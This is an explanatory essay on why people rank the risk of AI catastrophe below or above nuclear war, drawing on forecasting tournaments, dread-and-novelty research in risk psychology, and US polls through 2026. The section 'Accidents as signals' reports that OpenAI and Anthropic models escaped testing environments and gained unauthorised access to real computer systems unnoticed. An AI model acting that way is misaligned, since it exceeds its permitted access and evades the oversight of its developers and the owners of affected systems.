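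A follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed about AI gives another reason to check what period a forecast covers. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important domains by then. When the organisers extended the period to 1,000 years and included outcomes such as AI halving the population, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Karger, the Institute's research director, concludes in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the two groups disagree strongly about when the danger will come. A sceptic might therefore rank AI below nuclear war for this century but above it for the next few centuries.

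### Which risk should get the money?

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one, but they still tended to favour spending on AI. Participants divided an extra 10,000 dollars among the risks, and then the working time of 100 new researchers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share each time. Participants also divided 50 billion dollars as if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Experts again gave AI the most. Superforecasters did too before the tournament, but afterwards they gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the margin, but that nuclear risk should get more in total.

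### Two earlier estimates

The fivefold ratio had appeared before the tournament. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates were a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100 and a 1% chance that nuclear war would. But respondents thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill at least a billion people, with median estimates of 10% and 5%. The AI estimate was 5% for both outcomes, perhaps because respondents thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

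The philosopher Toby Ord gave a far larger ratio, 100 to 1, in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 10% from AI that does not share human values and 0.1% from nuclear war. Some of the extra gap arises because Ord estimated existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Even with the broader definition, his nuclear figure is close to the superforecasters' 0.074% and well below the nuclear experts' 0.55%. His ratio is so large because he combined that low figure with an AI estimate considerably higher than the experts'.

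The three sources are less independent than they seem. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom were colleagues at Oxford, and the tournament's organisers included Ord's nuclear estimate and the 2008 results in the background material for their nuclear questions. Some participants may have started from those numbers and adjusted them.

### Newer estimates mostly cover one risk

According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), as of March 2026 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That leaves only about 2 points for all other causes, so nuclear war must rank below AI.

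Surveys of AI researchers cover only AI, so they can't be used to rank the two risks. The largest, in 2023, included 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares report that the mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures. The question also had no end date, unlike the tournament's forecasts for 2100.

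*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments about AI risk may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek the arguments out. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports more recent and much higher estimates from three individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. People who volunteer such numbers in public are not a representative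 sample of the field, and none of the three statements compares AI with nuclear war.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right.

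In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The specialists' 5% isn't directly comparable to the AI researchers' 5%, because the AI researchers were asked about a far more severe outcome.

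Even two nuclear studies can be hard to reconcile. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. The group in the later study gave only a 1% chance, by 2045, to an event with about an eightieth as many deaths. The panels were different and the second deadline was earlier, but a much milder event should still be much more likely. If a change of panel can outweigh an eightyfold difference in deaths, comparing a nuclear estimate from one study with an AI estimate from another could put either risk first.

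The Forecasting Research Institute also has a panel of experts who make repeated predictions about AI progress, but it too covers only AI. The largest recent exercise of this kind, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is also limited to AI. It was a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, in which participants gave anonymous ratings with reasons, saw what the others said, and rated again. Over three rounds, they estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause various levels of harm within five years. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Among the five most severe risks, the highest mean estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

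These percentages are much higher than the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave to a catastrophe by 2030, but the Delphi study used a much lower threshold. Its catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or something as hard to measure as the global collapse of democracy. Inequality and unemployment exceeded 10% even in a scenario with practical safeguards, though presumably no one expected them to kill a tenth of humanity. Nuclear war was not one of the 24 risks, but one item covered the use of AI to develop or use weapons, including nuclear ones. Experts who feared a nuclear war that began with AI could therefore have scored an AI risk higher.

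## Does dread explain the ranking?

Few things frighten people as much as nuclear war, and people tend to rate whatever they dread as highly risky, so dread probably explains some of nuclear war's lead over AI in the polls. It is hard to tell how much, because no published map of perceived risks includes both nuclear war and AI, and several poll results fit other explanations just as well.

### How psychologists measure dread

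*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two ways to study risk. Researchers can combine the probability of a harm with its size, which is difficult when both are uncertain, or they can ask people to rate on a scale how threatening they find something. Psychologists in the psychometric paradigm use the second approach, which goes back to a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues.

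The researchers first chose 30 activities and technologies. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, a review of research on regulation, they asked people to rate each one on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it takes effect, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much people can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how severe its consequences are. They then averaged the answers to give each hazard a score for each quality.

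The nine scores overlap. For instance, people tend to dread the hazards they consider deadly, so a hazard's score for dread partly predicts its score for deadliness. Researchers use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find these overlaps and reduce the qualities to a few underlying dimensions. They name each dimension themselves, based on which qualities go together. They then check whether a hazard's position on each dimension predicts how risky people say it is.

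Slovic published the best-known map of this kind in *Science* in 1987. It covered 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Hazards scored high on one axis, dread risk, if people saw them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. They scored high on the other, unknown risk, if they seemed new, unobservable, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear weapons were at the extreme of dread risk, and AI was not among the hazards covered.

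People judged the hazards with high dread scores to be riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. Scores for unknown risk predicted the demand for regulation less well. If the pattern extends to present-day worries, dread could raise nuclear war's priority as well as its perceived risk.

### Dread scores contain beliefs as well as feelings

Most of the qualities behind "dread risk" are beliefs about the hazard, such as how many people it could kill at once and how often it is fatal, although the name suggests an emotion. Someone who felt nothing about nuclear war would still have to rate it high on both. We therefore can't conclude from a high dread score that fear has distorted anyone's judgement.

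A belief about survivors could produce the public's ranking without fear. Superforecasters in the XPT ranked nuclear weapons above AI for catastrophe but below it for extinction, because they expected a nuclear catastrophe to leave survivors. Someone who agreed with them about catastrophe but assumed that either kind would kill everyone would choose nuclear war ahead of AI in YouGov's poll, even if they were no more frightened than the superforecasters. YouGov didn't ask respondents whether they thought anyone would survive a nuclear war, so it is unclear how many reason this way.

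The qualities that make up dread also don't always group together. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports a test of nine standard measures on Americans' perceptions of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The feeling of dread, catastrophic impact and fatality grouped together for all four, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate factor for two. If perceptions of AI follow the same pattern as those two, a person could consider AI very hard to control without dreading it much, and control and dread would be separate explanations for the ranking.

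### A map of 1,004 hazards

In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) produced a much larger data set, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. They recruited 1,506 people online to answer the question "How risky or safe is the following?" for 100 items each, on a scale from –100 to 100. A separate sample of 2,360 people rated 20 items each on nine qualities very close to those of 1978. Using separate samples was a good precaution, because if the same people had done both tasks, those who give high ratings to everything could have created a link between dread and risk.

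The researchers then summarised the nine qualities with principal component analysis. The largest component, which included dread and fatality, had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in how risky people considered the 1,004 items. This strongly supports the idea that the hazards people dread are also the ones they rate as risky.

The second-largest component didn't reproduce Slovic's other dimension, unknown risk, and it explained barely more of the variation in the nine qualities than the components after it. How new a hazard was and how unknown it was to the people exposed were tied to the largest component at least as closely as to the second. Across a wide range of hazards, then, dread and novelty may be harder to separate than they appear on the 1987 map, which matters for a technology as new as AI.

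Together, the nine qualities predicted 82% of the variation in perceived risk. (The match with the correlation of 0.82 is a coincidence.) When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words people associate with each hazard, the figure rose to 91%. The nine standard questions evidently don't capture everything that makes a hazard seem risky. Much of the rest appears to concern feelings and how common or familiar a word is.

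The map labels only 30 of its 1,004 points and can't be used to compare AI with nuclear war. But the correlation shows how far apart two hazards must be on the largest component to predict reliably which one people consider riskier. Suppose, as an invented example, that nuclear war is 1.5 standard deviations above AI on that component (a standard deviation is roughly a hazard's typical distance from the average). The predicted gap in perceived risk is then 0.82 × 1.5, or 1.23 standard deviations. Predictions are typically off by √(1 – 0.82²), or 0.57, for a single hazard and by about 0.81 for the gap between two. If the errors follow a bell curve, nuclear war would be rated riskier about 94% of the time. If it were only half a standard deviation above AI, that would fall to about 69%, not much better than a guess.

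### What people rate when they rate "AI"

We can easily guess where nuclear war would fall on such a map, because most of the answers are implied by the term. It kills large numbers of people at once, many of them immediately, and they have almost no control over it. Artificial intelligence is harder to place. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) treats it as a typical example of a hazard that seems new and hard to control, which would push it towards the dreaded end. But a person asked whether death from artificial intelligence is immediate or delayed first has to decide what sort of death that would be, and she might think of a self-driving car, an error in a hospital or a film about killer machines.

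In the early surveys, people's ratings depended heavily on how a hazard was labelled. In the 1978 study, people rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every quality. They rated X-rays as less dreaded, less catastrophic and more familiar, although both involve radiation. Researchers would have learned little about either from a rating of "radiation" in general. "AI" is similarly broad. It covers homework helpers as well as systems that might escape human control, so its rating is hard to compare with one for nuclear war. It would be fairer to compare nuclear war with AI catastrophe, or AI with nuclear technology as a whole.

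When people think about the risks of AI, they usually have nearer harms than extinction in mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich reported in 2025 that most people worry more about immediate risks, such as losing their jobs, than about a future in which AI threatens humanity, and that respondents distinguished clearly between the two. The Basel ratings are also dated, because Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

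### Ratings of AI catastrophe

Describing an outcome to people avoids much of this vagueness. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or be within ten years. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate 15 scenarios each. The table gives average ratings of likelihood, personal risk, and how good or bad the outcome would be. The researchers converted the six-point scales to a range of –100 to 100, so a negative number means unlikely, low risk or bad.

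| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Good or bad: public | Good or bad: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | –20 | –76 | 42 | 31 | –43 | –81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | –24 | 57 | 44 | –46 | –51 |
| considers humans as a threat | –12 | –47 | 39 | 23 | –43 | –78 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 | –51 | –67 |
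| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 | –34 | 3 |

Both groups rated AI that supervises private life as a higher risk than AI that destroys humanity, which could be because they thought surveillance far more likely. Probability can't explain the ratings in the last two columns, because participants made those assuming that the scenario had come true. In those ratings, the experts judged the destruction of humanity to be worse, while the public judged surveillance to be slightly worse.

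The ratings are unlikely to mean that Germans would rather die than be watched. The median member of the public finished the survey in just under ten minutes, which leaves at most eight seconds for each of 75 ratings, and hasty or careless answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale. Brauner and colleagues accept that the ratings reflect feelings more than careful thought, but they are still informative about feelings. The public felt no more aversion to the end of humanity through AI than to a loss of privacy, which fits the idea that AI ranks low partly because people don't dread it. To support that idea properly, the survey would have needed to ask the same people to rate a nuclear war too.

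AI's perceived risk might also be lower because AI offers people many benefits, whereas nuclear war offers none. Members of the public who saw AI as more useful also tended to see it as less risky (a correlation of –0.64), and Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found a very strong link of the same kind across 24 activities and technologies. But in YouGov's April 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools, who presumably find them useful, were more worried about extinction by AI than people who never used them.

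*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered voters in the United States and about 120 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, asking separately about the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than economic or ethical risks but higher in impact. At least for AI risks, this counts against the simplest version of the dread explanation, in which the severity of an outcome makes it seem more probable.

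### The public is not more relaxed about AI than AI researchers

In both of these comparisons, the public took AI more seriously than the specialists did. This is evidence against the idea that the public ranks AI below nuclear war because it takes AI less seriously. The German public thought the destruction of humanity more likely than the experts did, and rated it as a greater personal risk. American voters rated AI risks in general as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the gap in likelihood was especially wide for existential risks.

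The AI experts in the XPT, by contrast, rated extinction by AI as slightly more likely than the public sample did. Recruitment probably explains much of this, since the tournament attracted people interested in existential risk. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 AI researchers through academic networks and public email lists. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000, but only about 1.5% took part, so their sample may not represent the field either.

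The public's median estimate was 2% for both extinction by nuclear war and extinction by AI, about 27 times the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war and about five times their estimate for AI. Dread could explain the larger gap for nuclear war, the more dreaded hazard, if it inflates probabilities. But the larger gap would also appear if people gave the same small round number for anything unlikely, whatever they felt about it, because the superforecasters' estimate was lower for nuclear war.

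Specialists may also be less neutral than the contrast with a frightened public implies. Slovic reported in 1987 that experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths per year, with little influence from dread. That finding is hard to apply to nuclear war or AI catastrophe, because neither has annual death statistics and a forecaster has to imagine how either would unfold, much as a poll respondent does. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except for the risks they are responsible for managing, which they judge to be drastically smaller. AI researchers' low ratings of AI risk would fit that pattern, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the researchers know more about what AI can do.

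### Does dread make nuclear war seem likelier?

The polls on extinction mostly asked which cause was most likely, whereas psychometric researchers usually ask how risky something is. Dread could explain the poll results only if it made nuclear war seem more probable, or if respondents answered a question about probability by consulting their feelings. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* separates dread from probability and cites nuclear war as an example of something people dread intensely but think fairly unlikely.

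YouGov's April 2023 poll allows a rough check because the same Americans rated both their concern about each cause and its likelihood. If dread affected only their worry, nuclear war's lead over AI should have been larger on concern than on likelihood. It was smaller, at 20 points on concern and 26 on likelihood. The six-point difference means little because "somewhat concerned" and "somewhat likely" are different thresholds, but there is no sign that nuclear war's lead comes mainly from worry.

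Dread may affect people's judgements of probability. But people also have ordinary reasons to think nuclear war is more likely. The weapons exist, a government has used them, and several nuclear powers have recently been at war. For AI to cause extinction, someone must first build a system more capable than any that respondents had used in 2023.

Dread has a harder time explaining changes over time, such as the jump in nuclear war's share among Britons after Russia invaded Ukraine. Nuclear weapons had not become deadlier, and ordinary people had no less control over them, so most of the qualities that make up a dread score had not changed. The invasion changed how likely a nuclear war was and how often people heard about it. Dread may help explain why nuclear war was already joint first in January 2022, but the later jump needs another explanation, unless people's feelings about the weapons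 changed along with the news.

In another result from April 2023, naming nuclear weapons as the cause raised concern about extinction far more than naming AI did. This fits the dread explanation better, but a cause that is easy to picture should have the same effect.

These explanations are difficult to separate because nearly all the evidence is correlational. People who dread a hazard rate it as risky, but they may dread it because they already think it is risky, or its destructive power may cause both the dread and the rating. Researchers could test this by giving people, at random, an equally vivid account of either a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, with no new evidence about its likelihood, and then asking them to estimate the probability of each. If the AI account narrowed nuclear war's lead, that would suggest the lead depends partly on feeling or imagination. Measuring dread before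 and after would help distinguish feeling from imagination.

### Differences between hazards and differences between people

Even a perfect explanation of why the average person considers nuclear war riskier than AI might not explain why some people disagree. Psychometric researchers usually average everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns, and a pattern in the averages can vanish or reverse among individuals.

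In a hypothetical survey, Ann and Ben rate the dread and risk of nerve gas and coffee from 0 to 10. Ann gives nerve gas 8 for dread and 7 for risk, and Ben gives it 6 and 9. Ann gives coffee 3 for dread and 1 for risk, and Ben gives it 1 and 3. On average, nerve gas scores 7 for dread and 8 for risk, while coffee scores 2 for both. These averages make dread appear to predict risk very well, even though the person who dreads each hazard more considers it less risky.

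Real data are less extreme, but they show the same kind of gap. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey repeated the 1978 study with 382 people and a modernised list that included global warming and fake news. They recovered dread risk and unknown risk from the averages, but found only modest support for the two factors in individual answers. This gap may also explain a large disagreement in the literature. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* says that the approach leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained and that dread has little explanatory power, while Hussain and colleagues could predict 82% of the variance. Both could be right if the critique concerns individuals' judgements, since averaging removes most of the variation between people before the analysis.

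Attitudes to AI vary widely. Rafe and colleagues used survey answers from 5,255 American adults to look for groups who answered nine questions about AI in similar ways. They found four, which they called Concerned Pragmatists (43%), Extreme Alarm (29%), Moderate Skeptics (18%) and AI Ambivalent (11%). A single average would hide the difference between the alarmed group and the sceptics, and one would look for people who rank AI first among groups like these.

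Studying the alarmed group might not show whether dread explains the ranking, however. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered dangers on the road, such as speeding and drunk driving. Some people seem to worry more about everything. In the XPT, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons. A general tendency to worry would raise a person's estimates of both risks and could leave their order unchanged. To explain why someone puts AI first, researchers would need to know how much more she dreads AI than nuclear war, and none of these surveys of attitudes to AI asked the same people about nuclear war.

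## Does novelty push AI up the list or down?

Besides dread, Slovic's 1987 map has a second dimension, unknown risk, which separates hazards that seem new and poorly understood from familiar ones. AI is much newer than nuclear weapons, and its novelty could make people more afraid of it. It could also make an AI catastrophe seem less likely, because nobody has seen one and it is hard to picture. The evidence somewhat favors the second effect, since the people most familiar with AI tend to worry about it most, but both may occur.

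### Two opposed predictions

The first prediction comes from psychometric research. People who don't understand a hazard can't rule out the worst. If people think about AI this way, it should alarm them more than an equally dangerous hazard they know well, and the alarm should fade as they get used to AI.

The second comes from the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. K is about twice as common as the third letter of an English word as it is as the first, but most people think it comes first more often, because words that begin with K are easier to think of. The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it misleads people when news coverage or a vivid image makes a rare thing easy to recall too. Gwiasda of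 Ipsos called the same tendency accessibility bias.

The heuristic applies to imagined events as well as remembered ones. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students that a disease was spreading on campus and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining it made students think they were more likely to catch the disease if its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Someone who tries and fails to imagine how AI could kill everyone might likewise conclude that it probably won't.

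People can draw on real events when they imagine nuclear war. They have seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many know of near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, or the night in 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. For AI catastrophe they have mostly had fiction, from the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. Fiction makes a robot uprising easy to picture but also easy to dismiss, and it doesn't help people much in imagining less dramatic routes to catastrophe, such as an engineered virus.

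The two predictions could both be right, because one is about alarm and the other about likelihood. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction when Americans rated their concern, but only just ahead of the bottom two when they rated likelihood. We would expect this if novelty made AI both more alarming and harder to believe in. But this is only one poll, and a few points can change the order in the middle of such a list.

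### People who know AI better worry more

Comparing people in the same poll by how often they use AI tools is a better test. Frequent users were far more likely than people who never used them to worry about extinction by AI (63% against 37%), but the two groups worried about nuclear weapons almost equally. Worry about nuclear weapons therefore exceeded worry about AI by 32 points among people who never used AI tools, but by only 7 among frequent users.

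People who had never used AI were less worried about it causing extinction, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were the main source of alarm. The availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge events as more likely when they come to mind easily, fits better. Using a chatbot gives people a concrete idea of what AI can do, while they can imagine a nuclear war without any similar experience. But part of the gap could come from age, because younger adults worried more about extinction by AI and probably used the tools more. People who had never used AI were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, which their unfamiliarity with AI can't explain.

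Later polls show a similar pattern. In a late 2024 YouGov survey, summarised by MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults that March. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, and the share fell steadily to 31% among those who said they knew hardly anything.

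Age can't explain the March 2026 result. Generation Z respondents were far more likely than baby boomers to say they knew a great deal (22% against 6%) but slightly less likely to be very concerned (35% against 39%). However, the question was about AI in general, not extinction. Knowledge also went with strong excitement as well as strong concern, as 12% of the most knowledgeable group were very excited about AI, compared with 3% of the least knowledgeable. People were also rating their own knowledge, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that people's actual knowledge of AI doesn't match their estimate of it.

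Working in technology seems to make less difference. In a YouGov survey from early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

None of this disproves that poorly understood hazards alarm people. In psychometric surveys, respondents rate separately how well scientists and the people exposed understand a hazard. Someone who follows AI closely may understand it better herself but also learn how little its makers can explain. The first would make AI less alarming to her, and the second more. To separate these effects, pollsters would have to ask people how well they think scientists understand AI.

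### Accidents as signals

Slovic argued in the same 1987 article that the public response to an accident depends on what it seems to reveal as well as on the damage it does. A train crash can kill many people without much effect on anyone else, because people already understand trains and learn little from the crash. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody outright, yet it contributed to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. People took it as a sign that experts did not have the technology under control and that worse might follow. Slovic thought accidents were most likely to have this effect when the hazard was new and poorly understood. By that reasoning, even small AI incidents might alarm people.

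Two such incidents became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems, and at first neither company knew. Both developers paused some of their evaluations.

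The damage was small compared with almost any industrial disaster. But the incidents suggested that AI systems could escape their makers' control unnoticed, which is much of what people fear in a loss-of-control catastrophe. They also gave people a real example in addition to the fictional ones in films. Under both predictions, such incidents should raise concern, whether people are responding to a poorly understood hazard or to one that has become easier to imagine.

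### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though not fake, and said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

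Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay.

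Within days, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico, on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune reported that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half believed that the AI leaders issuing warnings were sincere, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

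Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. More of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%).

### Has concern about extinction risen?

These figures are high, but they don't by themselves show that concern had grown. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. The nearest thing for extinction is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The share of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov 2023) and 36% by December 2024. Over those 20 months, AI improved and more people used it.

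Concern seems to have recovered since late 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in September 2026 concern was 19 points higher than in 2023 among liberals and almost unchanged among conservatives. Unless moderates have become much less worried, concern among Americans overall must now be above its 2023 level and well above its late 2024 level.

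Other polls measure something different. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

| Date | Pollster or publisher | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
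| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | Same | 36% |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | Think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
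| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | See at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Question wording is a likelier explanation than real changes in opinion for most of the movement in the table, where the public's fear appears to halve between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than double by September. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", and the Yahoo survey also included people who weren't registered to vote. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and 66% of Americans were concerned in 2023 that they would end humanity, so many of the people who answered the question about "a technology" in 2026 evidently weren't thinking of them.

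SmarterArticles takes the rise from 53% in the Yahoo survey to 63% in Politico's as evidence that the September warnings changed people's minds. But someone who puts the chance of destruction at 10% could call that a moderate risk and also say that destruction is unlikely. If we count only the people in Politico's poll who called the risk significant or almost certain, the figure is 37%, which is 16 points below Yahoo's instead of 10 points above it.

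### Warnings, incidents or familiarity?

Questions that pollsters have repeated word for word show timing better, though most are about AI in general. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has barely changed since and was again 52% in June 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 40% thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, before the September warnings.

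Familiarity is a poor explanation for these changes. It may account for the jump in 2023, when millions of people first tried a chatbot. But AI use kept growing after that, while concern about extinction fell and then rose. Growing familiarity can't easily explain both the fall and the rise, though it may help explain why some people worry more than others at any one time.

The incidents came too late to explain why Americans' overall view of AI worsened. According to Quinnipiac, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, months before the news that models had broken out of their tests. Fear for jobs is a more plausible cause, since the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. After the incidents and the warnings, the share expecting more harm than good was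 53%, slightly lower than in March. Reuters and Ipsos recorded a rise from 36% in August to 39% in September in the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society, but a three-point change could easily be chance.

Public warnings best explain the rises and falls in concern about extinction in particular. YouGov's 46% in April 2023 came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Concern was lower in late 2024 and had rebounded, at least among liberals, by September 2026. Amodei described a similar shift in public debate in a January 2026 essay. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then given way to talk of opportunity, even though the real danger had come closer. The Yahoo survey fits this explanation less well, because 11 months before Coxon resigned, more than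 half of Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

Direct tests of warnings have had modest results. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to different versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% for a plain version and 61% for one that mentioned the technology leaders' letter and their fears, a difference well within sampling error with only about 330 people per version. But a sentence in a survey is a much weaker stimulus than a week of headlines, and many respondents may already have heard about the letter. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, which matches the split in YouGov's trend.

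The warnings and the incidents may also have reinforced each other. People are more likely to believe a researcher who says that AI could escape control if they have just read about models escaping from a test, and most people would not understand why such an escape mattered until someone in the industry explained it. The warnings followed the incidents so closely that separating their effects would require answers to the same poll question about extinction from before the summer, from August and from late September.

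Quinnipiac's 73% is higher than the 66% who in 2023 were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but the difference doesn't show that AI has overtaken nuclear war as a worry. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with than the idea that something will end the human race. Fear of nuclear war may also have risen since 2023, especially during the war with Iran.

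## How do control and responsibility affect which risk gets priority?

A person can worry about nuclear war and still want the government to spend its next billion dollars on cancer. Beliefs about control are one reason people don't always prioritize the risks they worry about. People disagree about whether they could protect themselves, whether a government or company could prevent a disaster, and whether anyone could.

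### Three beliefs about control

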